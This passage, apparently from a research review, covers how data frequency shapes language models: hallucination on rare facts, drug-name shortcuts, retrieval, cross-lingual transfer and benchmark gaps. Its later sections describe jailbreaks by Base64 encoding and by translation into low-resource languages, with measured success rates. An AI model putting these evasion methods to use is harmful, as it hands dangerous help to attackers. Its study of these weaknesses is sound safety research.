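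The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The training text contains no errors.
- Users ask about the same subjects, in the same proportions, as the training text.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in practice if the training text contains mistakes, if facts can be written in several ways, or if users' questions differ from the training text. Patterns can reduce errors. In PopQA, models often named the right country for obscure subjects, probably because they could infer it from the subject's name. The bound is useless for yes-or-no questions because they have only one wrong answer, so 2/w is 2 and the minimum error rate is below zero.

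### When a model can say it does not know

The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a model that always gave it would make no errors. But such a model would not imitate its training text, in which people do state birthdays, so its δ would be large and the theorem would set no minimum error rate for it. Base models usually have a small δ because pretraining rewards close imitation. Later training can change this, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable in finished chatbots.

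Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots continue to guess because benchmarks reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores more on average than admitting ignorance. They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it does better to abstain and score zero.

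According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, models often answer questions on rare topics with fluent false statements and no sign of uncertainty. But models differ widely in how often they do this. Rayeed and colleagues ran a harder version of their drug test that included the option "Not enough information to tell". On contraindications, meaning who should not take a drug, OLMo-2-7B was right 33.0% of the time and wrong 64.0% of the time. Granite-3.1-8B was right only 12.8% of the time, but it abstained 67.5% of the time and was wrong about 20% of the time. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank OLMo-2-7B higher, although that model gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

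### Brand names and the endings of drug names

A question about a common fact can become difficult if it uses a rare name. Patients often know a medicine by its brand name, such as Advil, while exam questions and web text more often use the generic name, ibuprofen. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 76.6% to 69.7%.

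When Gallifant and colleagues asked directly which brand name matched which generic drug, the larger models were right more than 97% of the time. They had learned that the two names meant the same drug but didn't always apply this when answering another question.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They found 99% of the test questions from one exam set in a public training corpus, and 34% of those from the other. This evidence is hard to interpret, because scores fell less on the set with more questions in the corpus. The models may have remembered those questions well enough to answer them despite the change of name.

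*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when they know little about a drug. Many drug names have a standard ending that shows their class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. The study attached real endings to invented stems to make names such as "dimicillin". Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, treated these names as real drugs more often than they did wholly invented words.

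Mo and colleagues then measured how much three smaller models relied on the ending when the drug was real. They compared the probability that a model gave to the correct definition for the real name, for an invented stem with the real ending and for a wholly invented name:

affix score = (p_ending − p_invented) / (p_real − p_invented)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three quarters of the model's apparent knowledge. The researchers averaged the score over ten invented variants of each name.

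They applied the method to 653 drugs. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, relied mainly on the ending of the name for 12% to 18% of the drugs, depending on the type of question. For another 51% to 59%, it responded to the real name much as it did to an invented one. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, reports that the model relied more on the ending the rarer a drug was in its training text. The evidence is modest. The correlation was only −0.21 in multiple-choice questions and was too weak to be significant in questions about whether a drug works for a condition.

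The shortcut often gives the right class of drug but the wrong details. When asked about seliciclib, Olmo 3 described the targets and trial results of other cancer drugs ending in "-ciclib". Most answers that accepted an invented drug as real expressed no doubt, so a user would have little reason to suspect that the model was guessing. Larger models probably know more about individual drugs, but the method can't be used on many closed models because they don't provide the probabilities it requires.

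### Improbable tasks and improbable answers

Frequency also affects tasks that require no factual knowledge. In a shift cipher, each letter stands for another letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are more than 100 times as common online as shifts of 12. In one example from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13. It decoded the same sentence with a shift of 12 as a fluent but unrelated sentence about the apocalypse, even though the prompt explained exactly what to do.

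McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, varying how common the task, the correct answer or the input was. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
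| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

The probability of the correct answer generally mattered more than that of the input. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces these predictions to a Bayesian analysis of what next-word prediction involves. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to two factors:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

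The first factor measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If a model applies a cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But suppose the model has learned the rule only roughly, and the first factor is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one that is 20 times as common. The products are then 0.9 and 2, so the model gives the wrong answer a higher score.

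Reasoning models probably make fewer of these errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. In the Wikipedia test, reasoning reduced Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5. These results suggest that working step by step makes a model depend less on what is common. But neither test compared probable and improbable answers to the same task, so they don't show how much of the effect in GPT-4 persists in reasoning models.

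### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

The most direct remedy for a missing fact is retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on the rarest facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had also done. Passages found by ordinary keyword search also improved accuracy, especially on rare facts, though the search was somewhat less likely to find the right passage for those facts.

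Retrieval can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top search result for each PopQA question, its answer changed from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The search result contained the right answer for 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second. Using retrieval only for questions about less popular subjects raised accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike.

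In the drug tests, too, the results depended on what the passage contained. Rayeed and colleagues gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters passages from Wikipedia and research abstracts. When the passage named the condition, accuracy on contraindications rose by 14.2 points. When it mentioned neither the condition nor anything related, accuracy fell by 8.9 points, mainly because the models abstained more often. Rayeed and colleagues consider abstaining the right response when the passage lacks the answer.

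Retrieval does little to help a model that applies a procedure badly. GPT-4 already had the rule for decoding the cipher, so retrieving another copy would probably not have helped.

Retrieval also requires a source that contains the fact. For 346 questions about contraindications, Rayeed and colleagues replaced the general passages with excerpts from official drug labels. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 questions where the label named the condition, and fell by 4.9 points on the other 211. Some of the labels for those 211 questions may have contained the warning in a broader form, because the question database often lists a specific subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where the label names only the general disease.

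## How ability carries over from English to other languages

When a model learns an ability or behaviour in one language and also shows it in another, researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. For example, about one page in a million in Common Crawl is in Fijian, so a model that learned chemistry only from Fijian pages would know almost none. Instead, it learns chemistry mostly from English text and needs only enough Fijian to understand a question and phrase an answer.

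### What languages have in common

Some transfer comes from shared vocabulary. A token has the same input vector in every language, and "hospital" is spelled the same in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so what a model learns about that token from English text is also available in the other two. Names, numerals and loanwords work the same way.

Shared tokens help less than one might expect, though. In *How Multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) took an early Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages and taught it to label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in Urdu. The model then labelled Hindi words with 91% accuracy. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar but different scripts, so they share almost no tokens. After training on English labels, the model reached 87% in Bulgarian but only 49% in Japanese. Neither language uses the Latin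 alphabet, but Bulgarian word order is much closer to that of English.

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* after training more than 10,000 small models. Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages improved performance in a low-resource language as much as enlarging that language's own dataset by up to 33%. The benefit depended mainly on how similar the languages were in sentence structure, and shared vocabulary added little.

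Many low-resource languages resemble no well-resourced language. Joshi and colleagues compared languages on 192 structural features, and 549 of the 1,139 values they recorded occurred only in classes 0 to 2, the classes with the least data. *LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on translation between English and 204 combinations of language and script. A language's family predicted the quality of translations from English about as well as its resource class did, while its script had no significant effect. This fits the idea that data from related languages helps. But whole families often have little data, and the study analysed each factor separately, so its results don't isolate the effect of family.

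Parallel text shows a model which expressions in two languages correspond, and it can help more than an explanation of the grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, using a grammar of Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. With the book in the prompt, models could translate some Kalamang, but nearly all the improvement came from the book's translated example sentences.

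### A partly shared space of concepts

Transfer between languages with different scripts suggests that a model represents meaning in a form that doesn't depend much on the language. Researchers have looked for this form in the model's layers. Each layer updates a vector for every token, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from a middle layer, which gives a rough idea of which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

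*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of open models whose training text was about 90% English. The models did tasks with one-word answers, such as translating a French word into Chinese. In the early layers, the lens showed the answer in neither Chinese nor English. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer became more probable than the Chinese one, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last layers.

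Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language but lie closer to English words, because English dominated the training text. They preferred this to the explanation that the model translates into English, works out the answer and translates it back. The logit lens can't show which explanation is right, because it can express a vector only as words from the vocabulary.

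Experiments that change a model's activations are more informative. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues copied activations from one translation prompt into another, and could change either the concept or the output language while keeping the other the same. When they replaced a concept's activations with their average over several languages, the model translated the word better. This is good evidence that languages share a common representation, at least of single words.

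English still seems to have a special position in that representation. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar steered models by adding vectors to their activations, and found that vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors from the language the model was reading and writing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, and separate features determined the output language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did, so transfer may improve with size.

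Most of this evidence concerns well-resourced languages. *Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) studied nine models on Yami, an Austronesian language of Taiwan. The models' activations grouped Yami with related languages and with other low-resource ones. But intervening on neurons that seemed specific to a language had no demonstrable advantage over intervening on random neurons. A model may therefore represent something about a rare language that researchers can't use to change its output.

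Some meanings may also have no exact counterpart in another language. Hsieh and Lian give the example of the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work but can also convey social rank and indebtedness. The English "worked hard" conveys neither. Hsieh and Lian argue that no mapping between languages can preserve everything in such phrases, though they accept that their evidence doesn't rule out that more data could solve the problem.

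### Competition for capacity

Adding languages to the training mixture can also make a model worse at each of them, because the model has a fixed number of parameters to store everything it learns. This effect is known as the curse of multilinguality.

The term comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which compared models of the same size trained on 7 to 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially in low-resource languages, but performance fell as more were added. Average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

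Chang and colleagues found that the effect depends on how much text a language has. Models did worse on high-resource languages in every multilingual setting, since text in other languages helped little and took up capacity. Performance on low-resource languages improved at first, then fell as more text in other languages was added. The largest of these models had only 45 million parameters, so they ran out of capacity much sooner than a current model would.

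A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Most published scaling laws cover only English. *ATLAS* (2025) extends them to multilingual training. It measures how much training on one language helps or hinders another, for every pairing of 38 languages. It also fits a scaling law for the curse of multilinguality, the drop in performance on each language as a model of fixed size is trained on more languages.

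According to that law, a developer who doubles the number of languages can keep performance in each one constant by making the model 1.18 times as large and training it on 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then has 83% as much text as before, and transfer from the others makes up the difference. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameter count times token count, so it about doubles (1.18 × 1.66 ≈ 1.96).

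By this estimate, the curse is mild for a developer willing to pay for a larger training run. For the rarest languages, the shortage of text is probably the harder limit, because making a model larger does not increase the amount of text written in a language such as Fijian. Developers' choices matter too. Only 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were non-English, and *ATLAS* describes the Llama 3 technical report as the only one from a commercial laboratory to discuss multilingual scaling laws, and then only briefly.

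### How large the gaps are now

The translation test by Burkert and colleagues gives the clearest comparison between languages, because it uses the same English sentences for every language. A score of 1 means all the meaning survived translation into the language and back. The table shows the average scores across all the models they tested.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Translation score |
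|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Across 29 languages, the correlation between these scores and the logarithm of web share is 0.86. Being related to English doesn't seem to explain this, because the correlation is 0.86 among the ten Indo-European languages and 0.84 among the other 19.

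Maltese is the main exception. It scores well above the value of about 0.47 that a straight line from Fijian to German would predict. Burkert and colleagues point to parallel text and institutional support, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which publishes its laws in all its official languages. Shared words may also contribute, because Maltese uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed much of its vocabulary from Italian and Sicilian. The study didn't test either explanation.

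On this test, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages shrank from 0.49 for models released in 2024 to 0.34 for those of mid-2026. The average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource ones. High-resource languages had little room to improve, which explains part of the narrowing, but the gain in low-resource languages is large in its own right. The best recent models score about 0.74 in those languages. Reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average.

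Multiple-choice tests of knowledge show a much smaller gap. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives each model's score on translated exam questions as a percentage of its English score. The table compares two models from late 2026 with two older ones from Anthropic's earlier *multilingual support* page.

| Language | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
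|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The strongest model now does almost as well in Yoruba as in English. The smaller Haiku 5.5 still scores 13% lower in Yoruba, which matters because many applications use small models to save money. The old and new columns use different translations of the questions, so small differences between them mean little, but translation differences probably don't explain a rise from 78.9% to 98.5%. The lowest figures overstate ability because the questions have four options. If a model scores 80% in English, guessing in another language would still give it about 31% of its English score.

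High scores on such tests don't show that a model is proficient in the language. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared three open models with and without reasoning. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test closely tracked scores on an English one (correlation 0.83), and the link was even closer between translated and English mathematics problems (0.94). They also classified one model's errors and found that over 96% of those on the knowledge test in Bengali and Chinese came from missing knowledge rather than misreading the question. The models reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. An exam in Yoruba, for example, therefore mainly tests whether the model can read Yoruba well enough to use knowledge it gained from English.

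When Skorobogat and colleagues tested translation through sequences of languages and back into English, the best open models scored above 88 out of 100 on high-resource sequences and below 50 on low-resource ones. They treat 80 as the minimum for use without human review. Errors accumulate along a sequence, so a single translation would probably score higher. Test scores also correlated closely with users' ratings of the models (0.94), but that comparison covered only six model configurations and seven well-resourced languages.

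Language models still make translation errors even in the most common languages. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages for the Last Translation Benchmark. Contributors wrote a correct translation of each example and rules for checking other translations. The organisers accepted an example only if most of the machine translations on their platform broke at least one rule. In one English example, two nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, but leading models translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses.

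On a subset of 911 examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 29 models and passed between 37% and 44%, depending on which model checked the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol passed between 28% and 36%. The results don't include any Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude Fable model. They are also weak evidence about ordinary translation or the gap between languages, because contributors chose the examples to make models fail and most involve languages with plenty of data. But they show that models can make many errors of idiom, slang and context even in languages where they perform nearly as well as in English.

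The evidence suggests that the gap is closing quickly for reading and answering exam questions, and more slowly for translation. But this evidence covers only a small part of the world's languages. Burkert and colleagues chose languages with a settled written standard, which excluded Kurdish, and Anthropic's table has 15 languages. Progress in Yoruba is weak evidence of progress in a language with no Wikipedia and no official spelling.

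### Why writing is harder than reading

An English speaker who has never studied Dutch can probably guess what "De winter is koud" means from familiar words and context, but couldn't have written it, because writing requires choosing every word and ending correctly. For a similar reason, a model translates from a rare language into English more easily than the reverse, since it only has to read the rare language and can write in the one it handles best.

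Lian and colleagues compared translation from English with translation into English, using ten sentences per language, or about 2,000 translations in each direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, returned nothing for 73 of the translations from English and seven of those into English. Most of the empty answers involved languages in class 0. For Kabiyé, a language of Togo, seven of the ten translations from English were empty, but none of those into English were.

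The translations that the model did produce showed the same asymmetry. Lian and colleagues scored them with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 43.9 for translations from English and 64.3 for translations into English. Quality also correlated more strongly with a language's resource class when the model translated into that language (a rank correlation of 0.60) than when it translated from it (0.47).

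Lian and colleagues call these results preliminary because they come from a single run. The average chrF scores for the two directions are also not strictly on the same scale, because the texts being scored are in different languages. The English sentences were the originals, taken from Wikimedia sites and public since 2022, so the model may have been trained on them. That would raise its scores for translation into English. Neither problem explains the empty answers well, so the asymmetry is probably real, but the tenfold difference comes from one fast model from 2025 and may be smaller now.

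The asymmetry helps explain why the main tests give different results. A multiple-choice exam in Yoruba doesn't require the model to write Yoruba, while a round trip requires it to write the language and then read its own text. Burkert and colleagues can't tell which step caused an error. If writing was the weaker step, their models may understand Fijian considerably better than a score of 0.29 suggests.

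Models also have trouble reading low-resource languages. In the Last Translation Benchmark, 73% of examples are translations into English, and models fail most of them. One example is a sentence in Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, that means "What's your name?" One model translated it as a question about a rabbit, and another responded that it couldn't translate it.

### How much ability a harmful answer requires

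For a harmful request to succeed, the model has to understand it, fail to refuse it and give an answer good enough to be of use. The attack success rate is the product of the three:

attack success rate = U × C × Q

Here U is the share of harmful requests the model understands, C is the share of understood requests that it doesn't refuse, and Q is the share of the resulting answers that are good enough to do harm.

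Suppose an older model understands 30% of harmful requests in some language, fails to refuse 80% of those, and gives useful answers to 20% of the requests it doesn't refuse. Its attack success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 5%. A newer model understands 90%, fails to refuse 50% of those, and answers 80% of the unrefused requests usefully, which gives 36%. The newer model refuses a larger share of the requests it understands, yet it gives more than seven times as many harmful answers. Weak refusals therefore matter most in low-resource languages where models are gaining ability quickly.

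How well a model must know a language to cause harm depends on the type of harm. A threatening message can do damage despite bad grammar, but technical instructions may fail because of one wrong quantity. A model's poor writing in the user's language also offers little protection if the model replies in English and the user can read English.

Tests of whether models can help with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), although the people who pose these threats also work in other languages. The signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognised the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

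## Why refusals learned mostly in English can fail in other languages

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. To teach it to refuse, developers collect harmful requests and acceptable responses, mostly in English, and train the model on them in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the acceptable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The main model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

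Different rules can fit the training examples equally well. A model that refuses every English request for help with a poisoning may have learned to refuse such requests in general, or to refuse only English sentences that resemble those in its training data. The two rules produce different results only on inputs missing from that data, such as the same request in Fijian.

### Mismatched generalization

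Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. One is competing objectives, where a prompt sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, for example by demanding an answer in a form that rules out a refusal. The other is mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training. It leaves some inputs unguarded:

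unguarded inputs = inputs the model can handle − inputs on which its refusals work

Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as plain letters and digits. The web contains enough Base64 for a large model to learn to read it, but safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023, answered harmful requests in Base64 that they refused in English. A harmful request that has only been translated is more like this case than like competing objectives, because it contains no instruction that conflicts with refusing.

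Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design new attacks. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' safety tests, and on more than 96% of all the requests the researchers tried. This shows that the ideas are good predictors of where safeguards will fail. It is weaker evidence about why they fail, because the developers had not published their safety data and outsiders could not check what it lacked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats mismatched generalization as a hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes them to small safety datasets, which make a model overfit to the patterns it saw in training.

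If the explanation is right, making a model larger will not solve the problem and may make it worse. A larger model learns more languages and formats from the same pretraining text, so it can handle more inputs that its safety training does not cover, unless developers extend that training to match. Wei and colleagues call the goal "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

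Developers can close a particular gap once they know about it. When other researchers tried Base64 on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, the encoding worked on only 0.2% of requests, probably because OpenAI had added a safeguard. Closing gaps one language at a time is harder because there are thousands of languages, and most have few available translators and safety testers.

### Refusing, answering and misunderstanding

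Mismatched generalization suggests that a model's response to a harmful request should depend on how much text it was trained on in that language. With plenty of text, the model understands the request and refuses it. With less, it still understands the request but no longer refuses reliably, so it gives harmful answers. With very little, it doesn't understand the request and produces something useless. Harmful answers should therefore be most common in languages with an intermediate amount of training text.

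*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) provides a good early illustration. The researchers machine-translated 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages and gave them to GPT-4. They read the responses and sorted them into refusals, answers that engaged with the request, and unclear responses. The table averages their results over the four languages in each resource tier.

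| Language of the request | Refused | Answered | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| High-resource | 95.2% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Medium-resource | 88.7% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| Low-resource | 21.3% | 35.2% | 43.5% |

Most of the change happened between the medium and low tiers, where refusals fell by 67 percentage points. Unclear responses replaced slightly more than half of those refusals. GPT-4 sometimes repeated a phrase endlessly, translated the request into English instead of answering it, or mistook a computer script for a theatre script.

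The differences among the four low-resource languages also roughly fit the hypothesis, though four languages are too few to establish a pattern. In two of them, about two thirds of the responses were unclear, and GPT-4 answered 16% and 29% of the requests. In the other two, where it seemed to understand more, it answered 43% and 53%.

The better-known figure from Yong and colleagues, 79%, counts a request as answered if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four low-resource languages. That is the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying. For someone who simply writes in one of those languages, the average rate was 35%.

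The three outcomes have no sharp boundaries between them, and a model can show all of them in a single language. It may understand a short request about a common crime but misread a long one about chemistry.

### How large the gap was in 2023

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, studied ordinary users as well as attackers. In a first trial, they gave ChatGPT 15 harmful prompts in 30 languages. About 11% of its responses were unsafe in high-resource languages, compared with 55% in low-resource ones. But the set of prompts was small, and they were difficult ones that OpenAI had used to test GPT-4.

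Deng and colleagues then built a larger test, MultiJail, which later researchers have often reused. It has 315 harmful English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine languages, three from each tier. The low-resource ones are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They sent the translated prompts unchanged to imitate a user who doesn't intend to get around the safeguards, then added a popular English jailbreak text to imitate an attacker.

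| Share of unsafe responses | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource languages | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Low-resource languages | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| English prompt with jailbreak text | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Other languages with jailbreak text | 80.9% | 40.7% |

For ordinary users, unsafe responses were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in well-resourced languages other than English. With the jailbreak text added, they were common in every language, and the resource tier made little difference. Deng and colleagues suspect that the English jailbreak text influenced the model's decision much more than the language of the request did.

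Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4, and both found that it answered about 1% of harmful requests in English. In low-resource languages, Yong and colleagues found that it answered 35%, while Deng and colleagues found 10%. The studies used different requests and different languages, and one relied on machine translation while the other hired native speakers. Any of these differences could explain why the early results show an effect in the same direction but of different sizes.

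### Whether more safety training helps

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried translating the safety data and got disappointing results, which suggests that missing examples are not the whole problem.

They began with GPT-4 and measured two things. The harmful rate is the share of relevant responses that were harmful, leaving out irrelevant ones:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

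The following rate is the share of all responses that were relevant, whether they were refusals or answers. In nine high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate was at most 2% and its following rate was at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, its harmful rate was 25% to 38% and its following rate was 65% to 82%. The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant responses, so it overstates how often a user would get a harmful answer. Across all requests in the low-resource languages, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer about 22% of the time on average.

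To find the cause, Shen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They translated an English safety dataset into high-resource and low-resource languages, so that both groups had equal amounts of data, and trained the model on it by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. They also tested Meta's own chat version, whose training data is not public.

| Harmful rate of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
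|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model was almost as harmful in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones. A gap appeared afterwards because fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in high-resource languages but by less than 10 in low-resource languages, even though both had the same amount of safety data. Fine-tuning on data in a single low-resource language didn't help, even in that language.

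Reinforcement learning may have done so little partly because the reward model was unreliable in low-resource languages. It picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%. The main model was therefore learning from scores that carried almost no information about safety in low-resource languages.

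Shen and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the bottleneck, because a model that barely knows a language can't use safety examples in it. To test this, they gave the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on many languages. Its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% without the further pretraining. But the rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, so the comparison doesn't show that text in low-resource languages caused the improvement.

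Poor translation could also explain part of the failure. The safety data was machine-translated, and machine translators usually make more mistakes in the languages with the least text, so the model may have had as much data in those languages but of lower quality. The base model was also weak, with a following rate of 33% in high-resource languages and 25% in low-resource ones, so the harmful rates describe only a minority of its responses. The experiment is good evidence that translated safety data can be insufficient for a model that knows a language badly, but it is weaker evidence about current models, which know many of these languages much better.

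### The same test on newer models

The gap has since become much smaller in the strongest models, at least on MultiJail. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 13 newer models in ten languages, including English, and collected 81,900 responses. On average, 24.5% of responses were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. The table gives each model's low-resource rate minus its high-resource rate, so a positive number means the model was less safe in low-resource languages.

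| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Three of the 13 models, Mistral Large 3, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1, account for practically all of the average gap. The mean gap of the other ten is slightly below zero. Lee and colleagues describe all 13 as models of 2025 and 2026, but EXAONE 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024. The two largest gaps therefore belong to small models from 2024, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which is consistent with the large differences that Aziz and colleagues measured in models of that kind. Mistral Large 3 is large and recent but still has a substantial gap.

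The paper's summary is somewhat too favourable. It puts all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within one point of zero, although Gemini 3 Pro is at +2.8. It also reports that the average gap of 2.3 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). With tens of thousands of responses in each group, a gap of that size would be highly significant if the test treated each response as a separate observation. The test must therefore have used far fewer observations, and the result is better read as a small average gap than as no gap.

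The MultiJail result has two limitations. The prompts have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on them or on similar prompts. The benchmark's low-resource languages also have many millions of speakers each, so a model that is safe in Swahili may not be safe in a language with a hundredth as much text.

The unsafe rates are also hard to compare with those from 2023. The average is above 20%, far higher than GPT-4's rate for plain prompts, although most of the models are newer. Lee and colleagues may have run the test both with and without the jailbreak text, since the 81,900 responses are exactly twice the number of prompts multiplied by the number of models, but they don't specify this in their description.

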